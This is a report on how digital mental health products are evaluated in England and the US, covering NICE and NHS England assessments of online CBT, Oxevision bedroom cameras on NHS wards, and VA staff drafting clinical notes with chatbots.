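Space from Depression has some of the best evidence in the group. It delivers CBT in a series of modules, and a therapist can review what the patient writes. NHS England concluded in 2024 that it can be clinically effective, achieves outcomes equivalent to other Talking Therapies treatments for depression and does not cause harm. The published summary of that assessment gives no effect sizes. Services can get the full report through an NHS platform or by email.

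NICE's committee had been more cautious about the depression programmes a year earlier. It considered 32 studies, 14 of them randomised controlled trials. Twelve of the 32 took place in the UK and used either Space from Depression or Beating the Blues. The committee had several reservations about the evidence as a whole:

- Most studies with a comparison group used a waiting list or usual care, and not the treatments that Talking Therapies would otherwise offer.
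- Only a minority took place in a Talking Therapies service.
- In 18 of the 32, some participants had anxiety or another disorder instead of depression. Clinical experts thought this mattered little, because the two so often occur together.
- Few studies reported adverse events.

NHS England's finding of equivalence may rest on newer studies or on benchmarking, which its criteria allow. Benchmarking compares the results of a programme's users with national figures for Talking Therapies. It is cheaper than a trial but easier to get wrong, because people who choose an online course may be less ill or more motivated than the average patient. The finding that the product does not cause harm also seems to go further than the evidence NICE saw, since a study cannot show that a product is harmless unless it measures harm.

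The evidence is weak for Wysa's therapy programme for generalised anxiety, which is separate from its referral chatbot. The programme consists of seven "conversations", each with a short introductory video, and patients complete four daily check-ins with a chatbot before starting the next one. It met NHS England's content criteria. Most of the material closely follows CBT protocols, and Wysa agreed to show the additional mindfulness material only to people who opt for it. But NHS England found too little research to show that the programme helps, and called it a "promising new product which is yet to be formally evaluated".

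NICE had also found only limited evidence for Wysa in depression, too little to include in its economic model. It allowed Wysa to be used for depression and anxiety only in studies approved by an ethics committee. A manager who reads only NHS England's list could mistake "partially compliant" for permission to buy Wysa for routine use.

NICE found that the better-evidenced programmes, Beating the Blues, Deprexis and Space from Depression, could be good value for less severe depression but were less likely than other standard treatments to be the best value. The model behind this finding left out the cost of training staff and setting up the software. NICE announced that digital therapies could release thousands of therapist hours, but acknowledged in the notes that it lacked the data to calculate savings for generalised anxiety or body dysmorphic disorder.

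### Why a waiting list flatters a product

In a waiting-list trial, researchers randomly assign some people to start the programme now and others to start it later, and compare their symptoms in the meantime. This is better than having no comparison group, because it accounts for improvement that would have happened anyway. But it doesn't show how the programme compares with other treatments, which a service needs to know when choosing between them.

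Suppose a trial has three groups, each with an average score of 15 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27. After ten weeks, the average is 13 on the waiting list, 10 with the new programme and 9 with the guided self-help that the service already provides. The programme's result is 3 points better than the waiting list's but 1 point worse than that of guided self-help. A company that compared its programme only with the waiting list could truthfully report that it works, but a service that replaced guided self-help with it would get worse results.

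Something other than the CBT could also explain the 3 points. People in the programme get attention from a practitioner and expect to improve. People on the waiting list know they are missing out, and may put off other steps that would have helped them. Both groups rate their own symptoms and know which group they are in, so hope and disappointment can affect the scores.

Usual care and sham apps also have weaknesses as comparators. When the control group receives usual care, researchers cannot separate the effect of a programme's content from the effect of extra attention, according to DiMe's *Checklist of Evidence Quality Criteria for Digital Health Interventions*. A sham app, which looks real but omits the active treatment, controls better for participants' expectations. But if spending more time on a phone is itself harmful, a comparison with a sham app will not show the harm, because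 both groups spend that extra time.

For a Talking Therapies service, the most useful comparison is with a treatment NICE already recommends. Because the programme may be cheaper or easier to attend, it only has to be "non-inferior", meaning that any disadvantage is smaller than a margin the researchers set in advance. If the margin is 2 points on the PHQ-9, the whole confidence interval for the programme's disadvantage must be below 2. Showing this usually takes more participants than a waiting-list trial, because the researchers have to rule out a small difference rather than detect a large one.

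Long waits for therapy are a reason to offer a digital programme only if the programme shortens them. Many people in England wait months, and for them the alternative to a programme that starts next week may be no treatment at all. But the programme still requires an initial assessment and a practitioner's time, both of which services are short of.

NHS England accepts a waiting-list trial as evidence of effectiveness if people on the list still receive GP care. It also requires outcomes at least as good as those of the non-digital treatment. Together, these requirements are reasonable, but the second matters more, and companies can meet it without a randomised trial.

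### What happened by 2026

NICE gave the companies with depression programmes three years to fill the gaps in their evidence. *Evidence generation plan for digitally enabled therapies for adults with depression* makes the companies responsible for collecting and analysing the data, and NICE prefers randomised trials for comparing treatments. At the end of the three years, the companies should submit their results, and NICE will decide whether services can adopt the products routinely. NICE will withdraw the guidance if the companies do not meet its monitoring conditions. The plan offered help with funding through a competition, but that still depended on approval of a business case.

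Two of the three depression products left the market before the period ended. NICE says it removed Beating the Blues in February 2024 because its supplier, 365 Health Solutions, was no longer trading, and Deprexis in January 2025 because it was no longer available in the UK. Beating the Blues had good evidence and met all of NHS England's criteria, but its supplier still went out of business. NHS England asks suppliers whether they have committed to maintaining their product and what it would cost to stop using it, but it passes the answers to buyers without assessing them.

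That leaves Space from Depression as the only product in the depression plan. In May 2026, three years after publication, NICE's *Digitally enabled therapies for adults with depression* (2023) had not been updated since January 2025. The only changes to its recommendations had been the two removals, so NICE had not yet decided whether Space from Depression was ready for routine use.

The five remaining anxiety programmes were also still conditional in mid-2026. NICE wants data on outcomes and resources, including recovery, deterioration, relapse, reasons for stopping, adverse effects, quality of life and staff time. It promised to review its guidance on these programmes within four years, which gives it until May 2027. It also advised services to allow for a change of recommendation when they negotiate contracts.

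Five of the eight products NICE recommended in 2023 remain on the market with NHS England's approval, but NICE had not made a final decision on any of them by mid-2026. Services have been able to treat patients with them in the meantime, which was the purpose of the scheme, but the temporary approval has already lasted about as long as a normal research project.

### The quality of evidence across 30 products

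Gaps like those in the 2023 evidence are common. In *Strength of Evidence to Support Decision-Making* (2026), Cooper and five co-authors from NICE, the MHRA and the University of Oxford examined nine NICE evaluations of digital mental health products. The evaluations covered 30 products for conditions including depression, anxiety, psychosis, insomnia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Some of the products were referral or diagnostic tools, so the paper's figures do not describe therapy programmes alone.

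The researchers found 78 relevant studies, but these supported only 25 of the products. The other five had none, and 12 had just one. The studies had these characteristics:

| Feature | Number of studies (of 78) |
|---|---|
| Randomised controlled trial | 42 |
| No comparison group | 20 |
| Waiting-list control | 16 |
| Standard-care control | 21 |
| Active control, such as another treatment | 21 |
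| Registered in advance or with a published protocol | 37 |
| Reported how they handled adverse events | 34 |
| Measured the use of health services or other resources | 21 |
| Measured quality of life in a form suitable for calculating QALYs | 15 |

The median study enrolled 180 people and analysed 129. Among the 66 studies with usable dropout figures, 24 lost more than a fifth of their participants, and seven of those lost more than half. People who find a programme useless are probably more likely to leave, so results from those who stay can overstate its benefits.

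Of the 69 studies with an identifiable main outcome, 60 achieved it, but many of the studies had no comparison group or a weak one. Only about half were registered or had a published protocol. For the rest, it is harder to check whether researchers chose their main outcome before seeing the results. The studies used 54 different measures as main outcomes, so buyers often can't compare two similar products.

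Cooper is more positive about the evidence overall, pointing out that it builds up over several studies. Eight products had at least one study with all the features the researchers looked for, including randomisation, blinded assessors, adverse event reporting and UK results. Another seven had all these features spread across different studies. Combining evidence in this way is a fair way to judge a mature product, though a safety report from one study does not fill the gap in another if the product or the patients have changed.

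The sample probably makes the evidence for digital therapy programmes look stronger than it is, because NICE tends to choose topics where at least some products have enough evidence to assess, and many mental health apps never reach that stage. Even so, the most common essential gaps in NICE's seven plans for collecting further evidence were costs and resource use (six plans), comparison with relevant care (five) and adverse events (four).

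### The draft British standard

Companies have not always known how much evidence they needed. When NICE consulted on its draft depression guidance, NHS England objected to inconsistency between the adult and children's products and said the work was meant to clarify the required level of evidence, according to NICE's *Collated consultation comments* (2023). A new British Standards Institution (BSI) standard should help with part of this problem.

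BSI's *PAS 709:2026 Digital healthcare* (2026), a standard sponsored by the MHRA, gives recommendations for clinical studies of mental health software that counts as a medical device. It covers studies before a product goes on sale and soon afterwards. Public consultation closed on 29 June 2026. BSI lists the approval stage as starting on 7 December, and the MHRA expects publication in early 2027.

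The draft deals with four weaknesses that recur in the NICE evaluations:

- **Controls:** what researchers should compare the product with.
- **Safety:** which harms they should measure, alongside the benefits.
- **Engagement:** whether people use the product, which matters when so many drop out.
- **Follow-up:** how long researchers should track participants. For its depression model, NICE wanted up to two years.

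Only 31 of the 78 studies in Cooper's analysis reported participants' ethnicity, so buyers often cannot tell whether the results apply to their own patients.

The standard is a code of practice, so its recommendations will not be legally binding on companies. Its influence will depend on whether the MHRA, NICE and buyers ask for studies that follow it. It also excludes health economics, so it will not close the most common gap in NICE's plans.

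### What a generative therapy product could meet

A generative product writes its replies during the conversation instead of choosing from text that clinicians have already approved. Many of the existing requirements would still work for such a product. A company could compare it with a recommended treatment, collect PHQ-9 scores at each session, follow patients for a year or two, and report adverse events and costs. Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, has already been tested in a randomised trial, though against a waiting list.

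NHS England's content assessment is harder to apply to a generative product, because two clinicians can read every module of Space from Depression but only a sample of what a generative product might write. If Minddistrict failed for mixing treatment models, a chatbot that drifts between them in response to a patient's questions should fail too. The criteria do not specify how many conversations to test or how many departures from the protocol are acceptable.

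Wysa's result suggests a partial solution. The company's programme is interactive but structured, and it met NHS England's content criteria, though it still lacks the research needed for full compliance. A generative product could keep a fixed plan for each session and use the model only to explain an exercise or respond to the patient's example. Assessors could check the whole plan, then test the replies with simulated patients, including some who mention suicide or ask for advice outside the protocol. A tighter plan would make this check more useful but would reduce the benefit of using a generative model.

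Updates cause a second difficulty. NHS England gave only partial approval to Mahana, a programme for irritable bowel syndrome, partly because some of its evidence came from earlier versions or from use without a therapist. A company that replaces its underlying AI model every few months would keep facing the same objection, and a three-year evidence period could end with good data on a version no longer in use. The company could keep the tested model unchanged, or agree in advance which changes need a new trial and which need only a smaller test. In late 2025 the MHRA and the World Health Organization set up an international group to discuss such "pre-determined change control plans", according to the MHRA's *Regulating and Evaluating Digital Mental Health Technologies (DMHTs)* (2025).

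Trials of the usual size also cannot rule out rare, dangerous replies. If 90 people in a trial of 180 receive the product and none comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 30. The same limit applies to trials of a fixed course, but clinicians can read all of its text in advance. A generative product therefore needs far more testing before launch and closer monitoring afterwards.

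That monitoring would fall partly on the practitioner. A patient's worksheet answers take a few minutes to read, while a week of conversations could take hours. If the software summarises them, the practitioner depends on a second AI output to check whether the first was safe. A service would have to decide which conversations staff must read in full.

NICE and the MHRA have started to work on these problems through a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and regulators will explore how to evaluate AI mental health products. They opened applications on 23 November 2026. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) explains that NICE will use the sandbox to test new methods without affecting its live evaluations. Until those methods exist, a generative therapy product that applies to NHS England will be assessed against criteria designed for a course that clinicians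 can read from beginning to end.

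## Camera monitoring of patients on NHS mental health wards

Oxevision is a camera system that NHS mental health trusts have installed in patients' bedrooms. It estimates pulse and breathing from a distance and alerts staff to movement. People can usually avoid a referral chatbot by phoning the service, but patients legally detained on a ward cannot choose another room. Several trusts used the cameras without asking patients for consent.

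Much of the public evidence about the system comes from the Lampard Inquiry, a statutory inquiry into the deaths of more than 2,000 people under the care of Essex mental health services between 2000 and 2023.

### What the camera does and what device law covers

The supplier, Oxehealth, changed its name to LIO in August 2025, according to the user-led network NSUN. Its system uses an infrared camera, so it can work in the dark. When a nurse wants a reading, the software analyses the image of the patient. Software of this kind can estimate breathing and pulse rates without contact, because breathing moves the chest and each heartbeat slightly changes how much light the skin reflects. The system also tracks the patient's location and activity and alerts staff to possible danger, such as a frail patient getting out of bed at night. It can record video too, which some trusts use to review incidents.

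Device law most clearly covers the pulse and breathing measurement, because it gives staff a clinical reading. An alert that someone has left their bed reports only a movement. Under the MHRA's approach, the alert probably counts as a medical device only if the supplier claims a medical purpose for it, and ordinary video footage does not count.

An examiner who certifies the measurements checks whether they are accurate enough to rely on, but does not decide whether a camera belongs in a bedroom, who may look at the pictures or whether the patient can refuse.

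### From six rooms to about half of mental health trusts

Oxehealth's system was originally marketed for police and prison use, according to Novara Media's *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (2026). Oxford Health, an NHS trust, put it in six rooms on a men's acute ward in 2017. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), the trust twice had to suspend testing, once until the supplier gave assurances about governance and security. Its report on the pilot noted a need for "greater transparency and openness from the supplier". The trust still extended the system to seven more wards in 2022. According to the same summary, staff and patients were generally positive when the trust analysed the benefits in 2024, but it had lost access to clinical systems that it needed to measure outcomes.

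North East London NHS Foundation Trust (NELFT) moved faster. In June 2021 it began a pilot in a seclusion suite, where staff confine a patient alone, and prepared a clinical safety case. The risks in it included wrong data on the screen, tampering with the sensor and staff failing to act when a patient's location or activity was dangerous. The trust judged all of these acceptable and found "no high-level risks". Two months later it placed a 36-month order for the system, covering every inpatient ward at Goodmayes Hospital, all seclusion rooms and all section 136 suites, where police take people in crisis. In 2023 and 2024 NELFT equipped every bedroom on 13 wards.

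A safety case for a seclusion suite is weak support for cameras in bedrooms, where patients sleep and dress and may live for weeks.

Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (EPUT), the trust at the centre of the Lampard Inquiry, began rolling out the system in April 2020. The inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 13 October 2025* (2025) says the system is in half of all NHS trusts. This probably refers to mental health trusts, since Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?* says nearly half of mental health trusts have it.

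### What the studies found

In 2022, researchers published what they believed was the first analysis of Oxevision's effects on the type of ward they studied. EPUT and NELFT had both already bought the system. The Lampard Inquiry (2026) later asked two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, to assess 45 papers. They told the inquiry in July that they had found no randomised trial of Oxevision on mental health wards, although one would be possible. The main studies are two by Ndebele and colleagues, one by Wright and Singh, and one by Kekic and colleagues.

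| Study | Design | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndebele, 2022 | One men's psychiatric intensive care ward, 31 patients, 12 months before and 12 after | Fewer assaults and less emergency sedation | No comparison ward |
| Wright and Singh | Two dementia wards, 12 months before and 22 after | Fewer night-time falls and emergency department visits | No comparison ward |
| Ndebele, 2024 | Two wards with the system and some without, not randomised | 44% less self-harm in bedrooms, relative to the other wards | Unexplained rise in self-harm on the comparison wards |
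| Kekic, 2026 | Combined incident data from six trusts | A "promising association" with fewer safety incidents | No formal test of whether the data were similar enough to combine |

The first three studies took place in one trust, Coventry and Warwickshire Partnership. The 2022 study had two authors who worked for Oxehealth, and Oxehealth employees were also involved in the 2024 study. A journal retracted an earlier version of the Kekic study because some authors had not listed their jobs at Oxehealth as a conflict of interest. They had given the company as their affiliation, but the journal hid affiliations from reviewers. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors.

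The 44% figure needs unpacking. On the wards with Oxevision, self-harm in bedrooms fell by only 22%, and that fall was not statistically significant. The rest of the effect comes from the comparison wards, where self-harm rose. The two percentages imply a rise of about 39%:

0.78 ÷ 1.39 = 0.56, or 44% lower

The calculation assumes that self-harm would also have risen by 39% on the Oxevision wards if they had not had the system. The 2021 evaluation of REACH VET used similar reasoning, but with far more patients. With a handful of wards, a few unusually unwell patients could produce the whole rise. Donnelly said the same pattern across many wards would have been much more impressive.

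Two independent reviews found weaknesses in the evidence. Griffiths and colleagues (2024) examined 32 studies of surveillance technology on mental health wards and judged the results too different to combine. They found insufficient evidence that the technology improved safety or cut costs. The consultancy SQW, in a rapid review for the Care Quality Commission (CQC), rated some of the studies as moderate or low quality and noted that much of the evidence came from organisations with an interest in the technology or from campaigners against it.

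Donnelly and Christodoulou concluded that the research offers "only limited and cautious support" for using the system on mental health wards. The reduction in falls is still plausible, because an alert gives staff a chance to reach a patient who has just got up, but the effect needs a controlled test.

### Consent, distress and missed checks

Current and former inpatients founded the campaign Stop Oxevision in spring 2023. Their representative, Hat Porter, told the inquiry that many patients found the camera intrusive, dehumanising and traumatising, and that there was a lack of openness about its use. The petition *Stop the rollout of Oxevision and invasive video surveillance in psychiatric hospitals* objects to round-the-clock monitoring of every bedroom without continuing consent or an assessment of each patient's risk. NHS England has acknowledged that a camera may be particularly distressing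 for patients with paranoia or past trauma.

Another objection is that staff may rely on the system instead of seeing patients in person. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports that Tammy Smith, whose daughter Sophie Alderman died in 2022, told the inquiry, "It actually takes away human interaction".

Democracy for Sale linked the system to four deaths, including that of an 18-year-old at a unit in Harlow, Essex, in July 2022. After the inquest, an official report found that staff had missed critical checks and that observation records were false. The Harlow case shows that staff can miss basic checks on a ward that has the system, but none of the four cases shows that the cameras caused a death.

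Trusts reply that the system adds to ordinary checks and does not replace them. NELFT's instructions called it a "safety net" between required observations. Oxford Health argued that observations can disturb patients' sleep and harm their relationship with staff, and that the camera could help with sleep and privacy. East London NHS Foundation Trust (ELFT) uses the system only in seclusion areas. The trust values being able to check vital signs less restrictively, but acknowledges a continuing need to prevent the system from replacing in-person observation.

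This reply is hard to reconcile with the financial case for the system. In a cost model by Malcolm and colleagues, Oxevision probably saved money on an acute adult ward and in an older adults' hospital, mainly because staff spent fewer hours on one-to-one observation. For the acute ward, the researchers assumed a 20% reduction in these hours, which was not statistically significant in the underlying data. Without any reduction, the system did not save money there. A trust that keeps all its observations in place should therefore not count on that saving.

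### NHS England's 2025 principles

NHS England wrote to mental health providers about camera monitoring in September 2023 and published fuller guidance on 7 February 2025. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* sets out eight principles for all NHS-funded mental health wards. The main requirements for a system like Oxevision are:

- **Consent:** Staff should always ask patients who have the capacity to decide. For other patients, they should seek consent from someone with legal authority, such as a parent or a court-appointed deputy. If there is nobody, they must follow the legal process for deciding what is in the patient's best interests.
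- **Individual decisions:** Trusts must never apply a technology to everyone on a ward. The care plan must explain why staff are using it, when they will review it and how the patient can withdraw consent.
- **Staff time:** Trusts should not use technology that they introduce specifically to reduce the time staff spend with patients.
- **Evidence:** Before buying, a trust must review the evidence for the type of ward concerned. If good evidence is scarce, it should run a trial and an independent evaluation before a full rollout. It must repeat the assessment before extending the product to a new setting.

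The principles do not specify a default setting, but if staff have to ask first, the camera should normally be off when a patient arrives. The requirement for a new assessment also covers expansions like NELFT's in 2021, which went from a seclusion suite to a hospital-wide order within two months.

The guidance gives trusts a useful checklist. North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust (2025), for example, reviewed its Oxevision pilot wards against each principle. But NHS England left trusts to apply the principles themselves, and NSUN called the document "vague and disappointing" because it did not halt the rollout. In its position statement on Oxevision, the charity Rethink Mental Illness wanted trusts to pause use until they could show they were following the principles. The Royal College of Psychiatrists took a milder view in *Use of digital monitoring technology in mental health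 settings* (2025), supporting digital monitoring in general but opposing blanket use and asking for independent research.

### Five trusts, five policies

The inquiry's evidence shows how much the rules still depend on where a patient is admitted.

| Trust | First use | Consent and default setting | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health | 2017 | Off until the patient agrees, though staff can override a patient who lacks capacity | Expanding, with 25 of 26 wards due to have it by June |
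| South London and Maudsley | 2019 | Staff did not seek consent | Not in use since 2022 |
| EPUT | 2020 | Off until the patient gives informed consent, under a 2026 policy | Still in use, with a wider review commissioned |
| NELFT | 2021 | Off by default in bedrooms by October 2023, on in seclusion and section 136 rooms | Ended on most wards, kept in those rooms |
| ELFT | 2022 | No standard process for seeking consent | In use in seclusion areas on 13 wards |

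South London and Maudsley stopped using the cameras after one patient's placement ended and the trust moved its seclusion facilities to a suite without them. It did not stop because of objections, and it reported no problems with the system.

In 2025, while considering a new four-year contract, NELFT asked staff to review the camera system. The reviewers found too little evidence that it achieved its aims, and little evidence that patients' consent was informed, voluntary and free from coercion. They recommended ending its use in all bedrooms and phasing it out elsewhere. In January 2026 a further paper recommended keeping it in seclusion and section 136 rooms, with stronger governance.

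NELFT already had an opt-in rule when the reviewers criticised its consent process. A patient who depends on staff for permission to leave the ward may find it hard to refuse them, even if the camera is off by default. Harger, a lawyer who spoke to Novara Media, warned that "consent is not a cure-all" and that trusts need a clinical reason for filming before they ask for consent.

ELFT's policy is the hardest to reconcile with the national principles. The trust says that patients in seclusion are often too unwell or distressed to discuss consent, and that asking every patient could delay safety checks. Those are good reasons to assess capacity quickly and record a best-interests decision, but they do not justify having no standard consent process, because some patients in seclusion can decide for themselves.

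Oxford Health and NELFT had access to the same published research, but one was extending the system to almost every ward while the other was removing it from bedrooms. Certification and a safety case could not settle the disagreement, because much of it was about privacy and the kind of care a ward should provide.

### The inquiry and the regulators

The inquiry had planned to hear evidence on Oxevision in spring 2025. EPUT then disclosed in a late statement that it had changed its policy, apparently in response to NHS England's principles. The chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, was "extremely dissatisfied", according to BBC News' *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust*, and postponed the evidence until October. In December, Brenda Campbell KC, the barrister for Stop Oxevision and others, asked Lampard to recommend that EPUT stop using the system in all inpatient bedrooms within three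 months.

One patient's complaint led to a further change. In March 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates unresolved complaints about the NHS, ordered EPUT to compensate "Miss B" for failings in its use of Oxevision. The ombudsman found that EPUT had not followed national guidelines and criticised its record-keeping, according to BBC News' *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring*. EPUT apologised. Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) reports that the trust then considered either pausing the system or continuing with immediate controls. It kept the system and adopted the opt-in policy.

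Several public bodies each oversee part of this technology. The MHRA regulates the medical device. The CQC inspects the wards and has a guide for its inspectors on contactless monitoring. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has opened an investigation into the supplier. NHS England issues guidance, but each trust writes its own policy and ward staff carry it out. In *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), the campaign group Stop Oxevision accuses these national bodies of passing responsibility to one another. The group published a mock invoice to NHS England for 40 months of unpaid work.

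The complaint has some basis. According to Stop Oxevision, evidence at the October 2026 hearings showed that NHS England had referred ten trusts to the CQC after the campaign reviewed trusts' practices. A regulator could have collected the same information by requiring every trust to report its default setting, consent rates and missed alerts.

Before those hearings, Lampard said she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that might pose an urgent risk to patients. She expected any early recommendations to cover monitoring technology, and said the evidence would be relevant to mental health units across the country. On 21 October, Stop Oxevision, bereaved families' lawyers and the charity INQUEST were still asking her to recommend removing Oxevision in Essex and nationally.

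## VA GPT and Copilot Chat, general-purpose tools in VA clinics

Unlike Oxevision, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat are general-purpose tools. The VA built VA GPT and gets Copilot Chat from Microsoft. Staff can use either to edit an email or write up a suicide risk assessment, and the VA allows them to enter patients' health information into both.

Most of what is known about clinical use comes from the VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's internal watchdog, which began a review in October 2025. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave an early warning in January, and VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) presented the full findings on 11 June. Both documents cover all clinical care and don't report on mental health separately. Every VA employee can get access to the two chatbots,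 so some psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers probably write notes with them, but there is no figure for how many do.

### From pasted text to a signed note

Suppose a VA psychologist has just seen a veteran with depression and wants help with the note.

1. The psychologist pastes in rough notes, a transcript of the session or extracts from the veteran's record.
2. They add a prompt, which is an instruction such as "write this up as a progress note with a risk assessment and a plan". They can write their own or copy a colleague's.
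3. The chatbot produces a draft within seconds.
4. The psychologist checks the draft, corrects it and copies it into the health record.

The prompt is an instruction to work from the pasted text, but the model also draws on patterns from its training. It can therefore add a plausible detail that nobody mentioned (a hallucination) or leave out something important. The fourth step is the main protection against both errors, and depends on a busy clinician reading closely.

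Small errors can matter in a mental health note. If a veteran says, "I've thought about taking the pills, but I wouldn't do it," and the draft reads "denies suicidal thoughts", the error is hard to spot because the same phrase appears in many accurate notes. A colleague who sees the veteran next month may rely on it. The VA has also been developing software that searches clinicians' notes for patients with access to guns, so an error in a note could affect what that software flags.

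VA GPT began to accept limited document uploads in September 2025, according to VA training slides. Neither VA GPT nor Copilot Chat could search the web during the review, so an answer about a recent drug warning might have been out of date. The VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat.

### What the shared prompts reveal

In its AI inventory, the VA describes VA GPT as a tool for administrative tasks and reports more than 95,000 users, according to MeriTalk. The inspectors found that the VA had no way to measure how many of them use it for clinical work. They looked instead at an app that two VHA employees had made so that colleagues could share prompts for either chatbot. It contained 135 prompts, and the inspectors classed 79 of them as clinical:

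- 56 for drafting clinical notes
- 17 for summarising patient care
- 6 for other clinical purposes

The shared prompts are good evidence that staff use the chatbots for clinical notes, but they do not show how often. People who share prompts are likely to be enthusiasts, and the number of colleagues who use a given prompt could range from none to thousands.

Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) points out that this number is not in the inspectors' report. It probably comes from adding the active users of two online discussion sites about AI, 10,997 and 4,835. Some people may have used both sites, and those who took part in the discussions did not necessarily use a chatbot for patient care.

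The VA encouraged clinical use with presentations, training, tip sheets and places to store prompts. But nobody checked the prompts centrally or tested what the chatbots produced from them. One of the department's AI leaders told the inspectors that the two products "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

Two small teams ran this work through an informal collaboration: the VHA's National AI Institute, which had three staff, and a team working for the VA's chief AI officer. They did not consult the National Center for Patient Safety, which oversees the VHA's patient safety programmes, before offering the chatbots for clinical use. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors that it should have been involved, "even for awareness", but had managed only one meeting about AI with the office that includes the institute. A team of three could have tested a few standard prompts for common notes,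 though hardly every prompt that VA staff wrote.

### What a 1.5% error rate means for one note

The inspectors had no error rates for the VA's own chatbots, so they cited a published study. It found a hallucination rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5%. Of the hallucinations, 44% were major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, as were 17% of the omissions. The inspectors quoted the figures correctly but did not name the model or fully explain what the percentages measure.

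Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments with 25 consultation transcripts in each, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The two error rates have different denominators:

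| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The average note had 29 sentences and came from a transcript of 110. If each sentence has the same independent chance of containing a hallucination, the chance of at least one in a note is:

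1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35

About one note in three would therefore contain something neither the patient nor the clinician said, and about one in six would contain a major hallucination. Fewer notes would be affected if the errors cluster in a few of them. A clinician who drafts ten notes a day would have to find about four hallucinations, two of them major, and 38 omissions, six of them major.

The omission rate also looks too low. The inspectors described it as the rate for sentences with relevant clinical information, but the denominator is every sentence in the transcript, including greetings and small talk. Dividing by only the clinically relevant sentences would give a higher rate.

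These numbers may not hold for the VA. Asgari and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and newer models probably make fewer such errors. Most of the transcripts came from mock primary care consultations, not therapy sessions. The average combines results from good and bad prompts, and it seems to include one batch of notes that clinicians wrote themselves. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe.

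Notes written by people also averaged one error and four omissions each in an earlier study that Asgari and colleagues cite. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. The 1.5% figure is therefore a reason to check AI notes, but it isn't evidence that they are worse than clinicians' notes.

The most useful result for the VA is how much the prompt mattered. In one experiment, a structured prompt produced 4 major hallucinations across 25 notes. After the researchers revised it, major hallucinations fell to 1 and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. In another experiment, they told the model to extract a list of facts before writing the note, and major hallucinations rose to 25. These are small numbers from one old model, but a VA clinician who copied that last prompt from a shared library would have had no warning that it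 produced six times as many major hallucinations as the alternative.

Newer research gives no single figure to replace 1.5%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies of medical summaries, lists reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest matches the figure from Asgari and colleagues, so the inspectors cited the most favourable result in that range. The rates are not directly comparable, because studies define and count errors differently. The checklist also describes a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested a model on data from elsewhere and only one analysed the risk to patients.

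*Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, a November 2026 study of consent forms, found hallucinations in 27.1% of 70 AI-written texts and in none of the doctors' texts. Unlike the 1.5%, this is a rate per document, and the comparable estimate from Asgari's data is about 35%.

Studies of ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, tend to score whole notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), reviewers compared 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments. The AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 overall and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough but slightly less accurate (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83). *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025) found that doctors' notes were modestly better overall.

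AI scribes have been studied less in mental health care, where their usefulness "has not been well explored", according to researchers at the online therapy company Talkspace in *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (2026). Of the hallucinations in Asgari's study, 30% were negations, in which the draft denied something clinically relevant. Such an error would be especially dangerous in a suicide risk assessment.

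### No mention of AI in the safety reports

VA staff report medical errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which the VHA shares with the Defense Health Agency. It receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

This offers little reassurance, because a report would mention AI only if someone noticed the error, knew that a chatbot had drafted the text and thought that worth recording. The VA does not label AI-written records, so usually only the clinician who used the chatbot would know. If they had noticed the error, they would probably have corrected it before signing the note.

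The reporting form also had no category for AI. The safety centre's AI lead said that a patient safety manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient and never identify the chatbot's role. If a misleading note led a clinician to cancel a follow-up call and the veteran then attempted suicide, the manager would probably record the incident as a suicide attempt.

As a rough calculation, suppose VA clinicians draft 1,000 notes a week with the chatbots, and the drafts contain major hallucinations at the average rate in Asgari's study, or about 187 a week. If clinicians catch 95% of them, about nine a week still reach the health record, or nearly 500 a year. The true numbers could be much lower or higher, and many of the errors would harm nobody. But with no labels and no AI category, the search would probably have found nothing, whether such errors were common or rare.

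The VA also had 107 health and medical applications of AI in pilots or full use, according to MeriTalk, including a device that helps doctors find growths during colonoscopies. At least one of these has probably contributed to an error or a near miss, so the absence of AI from the reports suggests that staff do not record its involvement.

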